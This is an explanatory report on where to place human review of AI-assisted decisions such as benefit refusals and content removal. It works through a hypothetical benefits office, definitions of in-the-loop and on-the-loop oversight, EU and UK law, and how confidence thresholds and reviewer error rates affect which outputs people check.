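# Human review of AI decisions: where to place it and how to feed errors back

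## What human review of an AI decision involves

In human review of an AI decision, a person checks what an AI system produced in a particular case, or what an organisation decided with the system's help. Public offices use AI systems to assess benefit claims, banks use them to assess loans, hospitals use them to read scans, and online platforms use them to remove posts. Software companies let AI systems change code and run commands. All these systems make mistakes, so an organisation that uses one must decide when a person checks the results and what happens to the mistakes they find.

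Law often requires some form of review. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions that rest on automated processing alone. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that having a person in the process guarantees little. A lot depends on where in the process the person reviews the decision, what information they can see at that point, and whether anyone hears about what they find.

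### One application, from form to outcome

A hypothetical benefits office that pays rent support uses an AI system from a software company. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider because it develops and supplies the system, and the office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority.

A warehouse worker's application form gives her monthly income as 1,400 euros, below the limit of 1,600, and she attaches three payslips. The form and payslips are the input. During processing, one program reads the figures off the payslips and another calculates a monthly average. The second program treats a one-off holiday payment of 1,050 euros on the last payslip as ordinary wages, so it calculates an average of 1,750 euros. Nobody in the office sees the processing. The output is whatever the system produces in a case: a score, a label, a recommendation, a text or a proposed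 action. Here it is the label "not eligible" with a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

The label alone changes nothing for her, but the office has a rule that turns "not eligible" into a refusal. It could instead have a rule that, for example, sends the case to a person when the system's confidence is below a threshold (deferral). The refusal is the decision, the settled choice about her case, which results from the output, the office's rules and anything a person contributed. It takes effect when it begins to change something for her, which happens when the letter goes out and no rent support arrives. The later outcome is that she falls behind with her rent and appeals, and a caseworker finds the holiday payment.

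Someone could have caught the error at several of these points, and a correction made at each one has its own places to go.

| Stage | What a person can check | Where a correction can travel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Whether the payslips are complete and cover the right months | To the applicant, or to whoever designs the form if many people leave out the same page |
| Processing | Whether the income figure matches the payslips | To the provider, which maintains the programs |
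| Output | Whether "not eligible" fits the file | Into this case, and to the people who analyse or retrain the system |
| Rule or threshold | Whether the income limit is this year's, and whether the right cases reach a person | To the office's own managers |
| Decision, before release | Whether the refusal should go out | Into this case, and back to the stage that failed |
| Effect | Whether a refusal already in force was right | To the applicant as a reversal, and back to the stage that failed |
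| Later outcome | Whether later facts, such as those in an appeal, contradict the decision | To the same places, perhaps months later, and only where somebody learns the facts |

Output review is a check of an output before anyone acts on it. This includes a check while a refusal waits in a queue for release, since the office can still reverse the refusal without harming the applicant. Decision review is a check of a decision already taken, and it covers the data, the rules and whatever a person contributed, as well as the output. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, draws a similar distinction in its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* It separates "human involvement" in a decision from "human intervention", a review that people can obtain after a solely automated decision about them and that could change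 it. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *Automated decision making* that involvement has to come while the decision can still change, before the organisation applies it to the person.

Even a careful output review can miss the warehouse worker's problem. The EDPS points out that an output may be the end of a chain of automated steps, in which the system has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. An officer who sees only an income of 1,750 and a limit of 1,600 will confirm the refusal, because the arithmetic is correct. She needs the payslips to find the problem. Better still, the system could have flagged the conflict between its own figure and the declared one. The EDPS gives a very similar example, a welfare system that finds income records at odds with declared income, as a case that the system should hand over to a person.

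Correcting the case and correcting the system are separate jobs. If the officer spots the holiday payment and changes the label, the applicant gets her rent support, but next month the program makes the same mistake with someone else's payslip. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, contrast this with a remotely operated robot, where information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to the machinery. They argue that decision systems take in information from many sources but do not routinely send the outcome back to any of them. The organisation therefore has to build every route in the table that leads back to an earlier stage.

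Several such routes appear in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Staff record and analyse every override of the system. Auditors review a sample of the decision logs (the checklist gives 10% as an example) that includes both positive and negative outcomes. Affected people have an accessible way to appeal, and their feedback is used to retrain the model or update the system. After a failure, someone works out the root cause. Most of this requires a record of what the system originally proposed. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, wants the system to store both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally carried out.

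The law separates outputs from decisions less clearly than the invented office does. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a company that thinks it only supplies a number may have made a decision.

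### In the loop and on the loop

Most writing about human review describes the person as "in" or "on" the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes these roles by what the person causes. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override one, or change the process itself. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A practical test is to imagine the reviewer is absent for a day. Applications pile up if the reviewer is a gate, while letters go out as usual if the reviewer is a switch.

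Requiring human approval and allowing a human veto can look nearly the same on a screen. In an older scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves, while at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. Level 6 is one step further towards automation on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind, because the computer acts even if the human doesn't respond.

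The paper uses a purely structural test for whether a person is in the loop, and accepts the odd results. An officer who must sign every refusal is in the loop even if she never opens a file. Signing does not by itself make her a "human overseer", which the paper defines as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the process and step in so as to substantially reduce the risks. A well-prepared overseer who can step in may protect applicants better than a bored officer who must sign every refusal. According to the EDPS, if the officer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, whatever her formal role.

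The answer also depends on what counts as the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic, so the same driver is in the loop for one task and on it for the other. Suppose the invented office defers uncertain applications to an officer and lets the rest through. As a single process, this fits neither definition cleanly, because only some decisions need the officer. It has to be split into two processes, which makes it clear that only some applicants get a human decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) raise this as a legal complication, since an organisation whose human input is generally adequate may still automate the decisions for a subset of people.

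For people on the loop, Baum and Laux distinguish three times of intervention.

Synchronous intervention happens during operation, while the person can still stop or change the particular decision. What counts is whether the person can act before it takes effect, however long that takes, so Baum and Laux include decisions that wait for a batch review. (Here their categories rub against each other. If the batch cannot leave until someone releases it, their own test makes that person a gate. To be a switch, the batch would have to leave on Friday evening with or without her.)

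Asynchronous intervention happens periodically after the decisions, through daily logs or weekly audits. It aims to change the system's future behaviour, for instance by adjusting a parameter or triggering retraining. An officer intervenes asynchronously when they read a month of refusals, notice the holiday payments and have the provider change the averaging program.

Anticipatory intervention works through limits that someone sets in advance. Emergency braking is too fast for a driver to correct, but a person may be able to adjust the distance at which it triggers. The invented office could rule that the system may never, on its own, refuse a household with children. Baum and Laux count such a limit as involvement, rather than ordinary design, only if it concerns a live process in a specific setting and people can revise it in response to what the system does. The UK regulator, the ICO,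 probably would not accept it as involvement in a decision. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the ICO's view that designing or building a system precedes any real decision and cannot directly influence a specific outcome.

None of the three quite covers the caseworker who overturns the warehouse worker's refusal after the letter has gone out. Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation and leave out auditing after the fact. Their asynchronous reviewer repairs the process but leaves the old decision in place. The applicant cares mostly about that decision, which is a reason to keep decision review as a separate category alongside their scheme.

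### Other meanings of the same words

AESIA's guide to human oversight under the AI Act uses the two phrases quite differently. It defines human-in-the-loop as a person's intervention in every action, which it calls *ex ante*, and human-on-the-loop as oversight after a fully automated action, which it calls *ex post*, with the possibility of reversing the action. AESIA usually recommends the first for high-risk uses and is wary of the second because the harm may be hard to undo. One of its worked examples resembles the invented office, in which a system proposes an amount of aid for a family and a public official validates each proposal. Baum and Laux, like AESIA, would put that official in the loop. They would disagree with AESIA about someone who can veto a payment before it goes out but need not approve it.

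A third usage turns the terms nearly around. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), a paper about AI agents, human-in-the-loop means that the AI drives the decisions and calls on people selectively, when risk or uncertainty is high. Where people keep the final say throughout, the paper speaks of AI-in-the-loop. Applied to the invented office, the three sets of definitions give these results:

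| Arrangement | Baum and Laux | AESIA | *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An officer judges and signs every decision before it goes out | In the loop | In the loop | AI-in-the-loop |
| Decisions go out each evening unless an officer stops one | On the loop | No clear place | Human-in-the-loop |
| An officer reads last month's decisions and reverses the wrong ones | Outside the scheme, unless the findings also change the system | On the loop | No clear place |

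Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop have other definitions too. In 2019, the EU's expert group on AI described human-in-the-loop as only the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and included intervention during the system's design under human-on-the-loop. *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats this wording. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute use "human-in-the-loop" for almost any design that includes human oversight, intervention and collaboration.

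In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers to a person who labels training data and takes no part in decisions. In active learning, for example, a system repeatedly picks the examples it is least certain about and asks an annotator for the right answer. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a loop, since the person's answers go back into the machine, but add that its designers did not build it to provide oversight. A company could therefore truthfully claim to have humans in the loop even if nobody looks at live cases. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask first whether it refers to training or to decision-making, and then what effect the person has.

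The causal definition is the most useful of the competing definitions to an organisation, because staff can test it against what their software does when nobody responds. It doesn't specify when the person acts, so a contract or procedure that promises a human on the loop should also state whether that person acts before or after a decision takes effect.

### The invented office in numbers

The invented office receives 10,000 applications a month. The system gets 600 of them (6%) wrong, meaning its output differs from what the rules would give on the true facts. A real office would not know that total, since it learns only of errors that somebody finds. The system's confidence scores divide the applications into two groups.

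| Group (invented figures) | Applications a month | Share with a wrong output | Wrong outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Low confidence | 2,000 | 22% | 440 |
| All | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |

Together, the office's reviewers can handle 110 cases a day, or 2,200 in a month of 20 working days. They correct 70% of the wrong outputs they see, which is their detection rate. They also change 2% of the correct outputs they see to wrong ones, which is their wrong-override rate.

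## Choosing between review before a decision takes effect and review afterwards

The hypothetical office can make 110 checks a day, and it must decide both what its officers examine and when. These are separate choices. An officer reviewing a refusal before its release can question everything about it, including the income limit, and an auditor reading last month's cases may only compare labels with payslips. People often merge the two choices because a check on an output usually comes early and a check on a whole decision usually comes late.

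What the officer examines matters, because an output can be right when the decision is wrong, and vice versa. For the first case in this table, suppose the law has raised the income limit to 1,800 euros but the office still uses 1,600.

| Invented case | Output | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An applicant earns 1,700 euros, the label is "not eligible", and the office refuses | Right under the limit the office gave the system | Wrong, because the limit is out of date and the refusal is unlawful |
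| The system counts the warehouse worker's holiday payment as wages, but an officer reads the payslips and grants support | Wrong | Right |
| The system makes the same mistake and the refusal goes out | Wrong | Wrong |

Officers who check only outputs will let through every refusal based on the outdated limit. The mistake affects everyone who earns between 1,600 and 1,800 euros, so one person who checks the limit once can do more good than a team that checks the cases one by one. A manager who looks only at final decisions will miss a different problem, because the second case in the table looks fine to her.

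### Four ways to place the reviewer

An organisation can require a person to approve each decision, give a person limited time to veto it, let it take effect and review it routinely later, or review it only if somebody complains.

| Arrangement | If the reviewer does nothing | Delay | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it can only repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory approval | No decision goes out | The queue and the check, in every case | Harm from errors the reviewer can see in the file | Harm from errors that show only later, and from the wait itself |
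| Veto window | The decision goes out when the window closes | The length of the window, in every case | Harm from errors that somebody spots in time | Harm from errors in cases that nobody opened or that the reviewer missed |
| Action, then routine review | The decision stands | None | Further harm in the same case, and the same error in later cases | Whatever happened before the review |
| Review only on complaint | The decision stands and the complaint goes unanswered | None before the decision, but the complainant waits for an answer | Harm that would continue after the complaint | Whatever happened before it, and only for people who complain |

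The invented office receives 500 applications a working day, and its officers can read 110. If an officer had to approve each one, 7,800 would be waiting at the end of the first month, and the last person in that queue would wait another three and a half months. With a one-day veto window, the letters would leave on time, but 390 of each day's 500 would go out unread. Baum and Laux argue that an officer who reads a decision and deliberately lets it pass still does something useful, since she certifies it, even though the letter would have gone out without her. An office can claim that benefit only if its records separate the decisions officers read from those they never opened.

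Waiting for approval affects people differently depending on whether they already receive rent support. A new applicant gets no support while her file is in the queue, just as if the office had refused her. A tenant whose support the office proposes to stop keeps receiving it until an officer approves the change. Mandatory approval therefore protects the tenant from both errors and delay, while the new applicant goes without support for weeks so that an officer can check her decision for errors.

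Reviewing decisions only when someone complains is cheapest, but it tends to miss errors in people's favour, because few people complain that they received too much. It also misses errors when people don't know there is anything to complain about. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports a warning from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that people may not know AI played a role in an important decision about them.

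### What decides the timing

Suppose the same officer could check a case before or after it takes effect, with the same chance of noticing an error. The work costs the same either way. The earlier check also saves whatever harm no later correction could undo, though only if the output is wrong and she notices. In exchange, everyone has to wait, including the people whose output was right. The earlier check is then worth having when

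p × d × U > W

where p is the share of wrong outputs, d is the detection rate, U is the harm from a wrong decision that later review could not repair, and W is what the wait costs each person.

In the invented office, d is 70%. For the low-confidence applications p is 22%, so the left side is 0.154 × U, and the wait is justified if it does each applicant less than about 15% of the unrepairable harm. For the high-confidence applications p is 2%, and the wait must do less than 1.4% of that harm. Nobody can really measure an eviction and a week's delay in the same unit, so an office shouldn't expect the formula to settle a close case. The formula does show how reversibility, urgency, volume and visibility each affect the choice.

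Reversibility determines U. A decision is reversible if the organisation can undo what happened to the person, which is harder than changing a database entry. A back payment replaces the missing rent support but doesn't return a flat the tenant has lost. The harm may also begin before anyone would say a decision exists. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), its paper on human oversight, gives the example of a system that picks out people for arrest and search. An officer may assess a suspect and let him go, but by then the police have already stopped him.

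The harm caused by waiting for review depends on how urgent the decision is. A two-day wait hardly matters for a kitchen renovation loan, but it can kill a patient whose scan shows a brain bleed.

When cases arrive faster than officers can read them, either the queue grows and W rises, or the officers read faster and d probably falls. The organisation can hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or accept either the longer queue or the faster reading.

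The formula also assumes that the officer can see the error at the time. The warehouse worker's holiday payment is visible on her payslip from the first day, but a fraud score may look plausible until the investigation ends. In that case, a reviewer who checks it early delays everyone and finds little. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. That holds for errors the operator can recognise by then. For other errors, later reviewers have more facts, but the organisation needs another safeguard in the meantime, such as a limit on how much the system may do alone.

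### Four decisions

A benefit refusal is partly reversible, the applicant can usually wait days but not months, and the evidence is mostly in the file. This favours having an officer approve the refusal before the letter goes out, provided the office has enough officers to keep the queue short. Delaying a grant, however, hurts the applicant, and the office can often correct an overpayment later, although demanding money back from a poor household also does harm. The office could therefore release grants at once, review some of them afterwards, and keep its officers' time for refusals and for proposals to stop existing support.

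An insulin dose is hard to reverse because the insulin can't be removed from the body and the patient can only treat its effects. In a worked example from AESIA, the system proposes the next dose, a doctor validates or adjusts it against the patient's blood values, and the patient then fills the pump. This works when there are hours between the proposal and the dose. It cannot work for a pump that adjusts itself every few minutes through the night, because the patient may need the insulin before a doctor has seen the proposal. For such a pump, the doctor has to set a maximum dose in advance and review the readings later, and the patient needs a way to stop the pump. A doctor may also approve the wrong dose if a faulty sensor reports a believable blood value and the doctor sees only that value.

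Waiting to remove a post can be as harmful as removing it. A threat or a private photograph spreads while it waits for a moderator, so the platform has a reason to hide it first and review it soon afterwards. Restoring a wrongly removed post is technically easy, but it doesn't always repair the harm. A notice about tomorrow's demonstration is worthless if it is restored a week later, though a holiday picture would lose little. Platforms also handle so many posts that review before a decision takes effect may leave a moderator very little time for each one. The EDPS describes moderators who have seconds to assess material that a system has flagged. A sensible split would be to act first on material that spreads harm quickly, and to have a person look first at borderline posts whose value depends on the date.

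An AI agent that tidies a shared drive can delete thousands of files in a minute, and without a backup the loss is permanent. Waiting until the afternoon would do little harm, which is a reason to require approval first. But a person who receives a list of 4,000 file names will probably approve it without reading it, and a file can look useless until someone needs it. It is better to have the agent move files to a holding folder that it cannot empty itself, and to delete them for good after 30 days, which gives people that long to veto the deletion. This still fails for a tax record that people open once a year, so deletions from the accounts folder might also need a person's approval.

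### What the law requires before a decision takes effect

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Outside those exceptions, a human has to take part before the decision takes effect, and an organisation cannot make up for a fully automated refusal by offering to review it later.

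In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. By that reasoning, review by a clerk who signs at the end may come too late, because the score has already determined the result. If the officers in the invented office nearly always follow the label "not eligible", the label may count as the decision, and the office would need a person whose own assessment can change the result.

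Courts have also looked at what the human reviewer actually does. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber had accused them of fraud and they lost significant income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court rejected this argument because the reviews were only symbolic. The drivers wanted information about how Uber's algorithms worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the court largely granted such requests in this case and two related ones against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company.

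The Dutch data protection authority went further in August 2026 and fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice of the fine from the French regulator CNIL, says the authority objected that no person had taken part in temporarily suspending drivers for suspected fraud or in temporarily or permanently deactivating them for low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber is appealing. It said that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

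The temporary suspensions matter most for the timing of review. The authority found that they significantly affected drivers, because drivers could not earn while suspended, even though Uber could reverse a suspension at any time. If the fine survives the appeal, companies will find it hard to argue that human review can wait until after a suspension takes effect because the suspension is provisional.

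The UK moved in the other direction when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before Parliament passed the Act, describes the main change. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most solely automated decisions, as long as the people affected can make representations, obtain human intervention and challenge the result. The Act keeps tighter limits for decisions that rest on sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore accepts review on request after many decisions for which the EU's rule would require a person beforehand.

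Much depends on whether a decision counts as solely automated, which under the Act means that there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. In a report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the safeguards. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough, and explains that it wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations are not law, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks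 to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government let its deadline for a response pass without making any commitments.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how companies build high-risk systems, and it leaves the timing of review mostly open. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Reversal happens after the system has produced an output, and nothing in this general rule requires a person to approve every case. Baum and Laux conclude that the article calls for someone who is ready and able to intervene, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, depends on whether a person took part at all. An organisation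 that uses a high-risk system to decide about people may have to satisfy both.

Article 14(5) is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The two people check whether the system's output is correct, meaning that the face belongs to the person in the database. A decision based on a correct match could still be wrong, for instance because the person should never have been in the database.

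None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions on public benefits, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so a benefits office cannot wait until December 2027 to consider at what point its officers should review decisions.

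### Prior approval at high volume

For high-risk uses, AESIA prefers prior validation even when there are many actions to validate. Its guide is not binding and leaves the choice of arrangement to the deployer. AESIA also acknowledges that volume often makes it impossible to check every action, but does not explain what an organisation should do when a high-risk system produces more cases than its staff can read.

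If staff must approve every decision before it takes effect, they may just sign faster. Suppose a proper check in the invented office takes half an hour. If the same officers had to approve the decisions on all 500 daily applications, they would have less than seven minutes for each. The office could then report that a person had approved every decision, although its officers would be reading the files less carefully than before.

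Something like this happened in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and sent them debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

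Neither case compares prior approval with later review, so they don't show that later review would have worked better. The same staff under the same targets would probably have rushed that too. They do suggest that a signature is weak evidence of review when the organisation measures people by how much they sign. (How far reviewers' attention holds up under better conditions is a question for experiments.)

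Baum and Laux argue that a person whose approval keeps the process running is part of that process and may lack the distance to oversee it. They suggest that when one person has to both approve decisions and oversee the process, someone independent should review patterns across many decisions. In the invented office, the officers would approve individual refusals, and a colleague with no responsibility for the queue would look for mistakes that keep recurring.

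The hypothetical office still has no one to read some of its decisions. AESIA's preference for prior approval makes sense where harm is hard to repair, but only for as many cases as people can examine. By the EDPS's standard, refusals that officers sign without reading are in effect automated. If no exception in Article 22(2) covers them, the office has to hire more officers or automate fewer refusals.

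## Selecting the outputs a person checks

The officers in the invented office can check 2,200 of the month's 10,000 outputs, so the office has to choose which ones. It could pick those with the lowest confidence scores, those in the categories where a mistake does the most harm, or a random sample. It could also train a second model to predict which cases a person would decide better. Or it could have the officers glance at every output instead.

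Suppose the office makes 2,000 checks a month, all in the low-confidence group, which contains 440 wrong outputs. The officers correct 70% of these, or 308. They also change 2% of the 1,560 correct outputs, which introduces 31 new errors. A random 2,000 would contain only about 120 wrong outputs, because 6% of all outputs are wrong. If the officers spread the same hours over all 10,000 files, they would have a fifth of the time for each. The last row of the table assumes that their detection rate then falls to 30% and that they still change 2% of the correct outputs. The next section explains why the detection rate falls with volume.

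| What the invented office checks | Wrong outputs the officers see | Errors they correct | Errors they introduce | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 2,000 low-confidence outputs | 440 | 308 | 31 | 323 |
| 2,000 random outputs | 120 | 84 | 38 | 554 |
| All 10,000, quickly | 600 | 180 | 188 | 608 |

Checking everything leaves the office slightly worse off than checking nothing.

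### When a check removes more errors than it adds

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the detection rate and f the wrong-override rate. A check removes an error with probability p × d and adds one with probability (1 − p) × f. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f, or equivalently p > f / (d + f).

With the office's figures, the break-even error rate is 0.02 / 0.72, or about 2.8%. The low-confidence outputs are far above it at 22%, while the high-confidence outputs are below it at 2%. If the officers carefully checked all 8,000 high-confidence outputs, they would remove 112 errors and add 157. Even with enough officers to check all 10,000 files at the full 70% detection rate, the office would end up with 368 errors, more than the 323 it gets by checking only the low-confidence group.

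A wrong-override rate of 2% does harm in the high-confidence group because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, which gives officers many more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one. The same formula explains the last row of the table, where a detection rate of 30% raises the break-even error rate to 6.25%, just above the office's average of 6%.

Checks also cost money. Suppose each error that remains costs 200 euros and each check costs 10. A check is then worth its price if 200 × (p × d − (1 − p) × f) > 10, which gives

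p > (f + 10/200) / (d + f) = 0.07 / 0.72, or about 9.7%.

Checking the 2,000 low-confidence outputs costs 20,000 euros a month and prevents 277 errors, which saves about 55,000 euros. Checking 2,000 random outputs costs the same but prevents 46 errors, which saves about 9,300 euros. The 22% error rate in the low-confidence group is an average. Some of its outputs may have a 40% chance of being wrong and others 5%, and the office loses money by checking those at 5%. If its confidence scores are accurate enough, the office should apply the 9.7% threshold to each output.

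All this assumes that every error costs the same, but a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong grant. An officer who checks refusals can correct wrong refusals but may introduce wrong grants. If a wrong refusal costs 1,000 euros and a wrong grant 200, the break-even for checking refusals falls to about 2%. For checking grants it rises to about 19%, because an officer who wrongly overrides a grant creates a wrong refusal, which is the more expensive error.

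This is the argument for selecting outputs by category or stakes. UK government guidance combines this method with selection by confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how public bodies test AI outputs, reports that the guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers. A category rule such as "check every proposal to stop existing support" doesn't depend on the system's estimate of its own confidence, and an applicant can understand it. Its weakness is that the office cannot control how many cases fall into the category.

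### Chow's rule and the share automated

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold its answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) treats his work as the classical starting point for research on the question. In its simplest form, Chow's rule is to withhold the answer when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of withholding divided by the cost of an error. For the invented office that ratio is 10/200, or 5%, so the system would hand over every output with a confidence below 95%.

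Chow's 5% is the result of the break-even formula for a perfect reviewer, with d at 100% and f at zero. The officers' mistakes account for the entire difference between 5% and 9.7%, so an office that sets its threshold as if its officers made no mistakes will send them too many cases.

Raising the threshold reduces coverage, the share of cases the system decides alone. It should also reduce selective risk, the share of those cases it gets wrong. In the office, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. At full coverage, selective risk is 6%.

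The trade-off between automation and accuracy can be much worse than that. Doku tested a model that assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Without a threshold, it was right 35% of the time. A threshold that automated 23% of the stays raised accuracy on those stays to 64%, and one that automated 3% raised it to 93%. To reach 98.6%, the hospital would have to automate fewer than 1% of stays. The scores ranked the cases in the right order throughout, but the model was too weak to automate many stays accurately.

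### When confidence scores mislead

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that nine in ten outputs with a score of 90% are correct. Chow's rule needs calibrated scores. If the office's system reports 95% when it is right only 88% of the time, the rule lets through cases with a 12% risk of error. Selecting the 2,000 least confident outputs only requires the scores to rank the outputs correctly by risk. If the ranking is wrong too, this method is no better than random selection, which would leave 554 errors in the invented office instead of 323.

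Yorke shows that the share of outputs a fixed threshold flags can depend heavily on how the model is instructed. She had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions that different public bodies might reasonably have chosen. Accuracy against labels from human coders varied little, from 68.2% to 70.3%. But a hypothetical rule that flagged every output with a score below 0.99 for human review flagged anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the version.

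With the standard instructions, the rule flagged 36% of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6%, up from 69.6% overall. With instructions to reason step by step, the rule flagged 0.9%, and accuracy among the rest barely moved, from 68.5% to 68.7%. Yorke took the score from one position in the model's answer. When the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final label, so the score may have described something other than the label, and the result doesn't prove that reasoning makes a model overconfident. An office could easily read the score from the wrong position without noticing, because the software would still produce a score and the rule would flag very few cases for review.

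Confidence scores can also fail because too many of them are at or near the maximum. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly by Scale AI researchers, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and required each agent to state its confidence. Some Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Even in the half of cases where each agent was most confident, about 16% to 26% of the answers were wrong.

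In the invented office, the 160 errors in the high-confidence group make up about half of the 323 that remain. The warehouse worker's refusal could easily be one of them. The program counted her holiday payment as wages, but it read every figure on her payslips correctly, so the system may give "not eligible" a score of 97%. An officer would then never see her file under a threshold, but would see it under a rule that selects every refusal where the declared income is below the limit.

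An office can catch some errors by running several models, or the same model several times, and checking the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, all eight versions agreed on 908 questions, but their label differed from the human coders' on 191 of them. The coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, since many questions touch on several topics, but an office that reviewed only cases where the versions disagreed would check none of them.

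### Old data and new circumstances

Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold reliably improves accuracy among the cases that remain automated exactly when there are no inversion zones. These are stretches of the confidence scale where outputs are right more often than those above them. He concedes that this condition is close to requiring that higher confidence mean higher accuracy. The paper's explanation of why the condition fails is more useful.

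Scores based on the amount of past data work well when a system is uncertain because it has too little data, as with a new kind of applicant. They can fail when circumstances change, because a large amount of outdated data still produces high confidence. If employers in the invented office's town started paying bonuses in a new way, the system would be most confident about ordinary wage earners, because it had handled thousands of similar cases, but many of its decisions about them would now be wrong.

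Doku tested this with predictions of film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For new users, setting aside the least confident quarter of the predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When he trained the model on older ratings and tested it on later ones, setting aside a tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than setting none aside. Disagreement among five models worked much better as the score on the later ratings, where the error fell almost steadily from 1.024 to 1.001 as he set aside more predictions. Together with Yorke's 191 questions, this suggests that disagreement is useful for finding unstable cases but not errors the models share.

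Doku recommends two checks before using a threshold, both on cases the model hasn't trained on. The first is whether accuracy rises with confidence across all cases. The second is whether any confidence band is more accurate than those above it. In one advertising dataset, scores with hand-picked weights produced such an inversion, which disappeared when Doku fitted the weights to the data. An office should run these checks on recent cases, since last year's may not reflect what has changed since.

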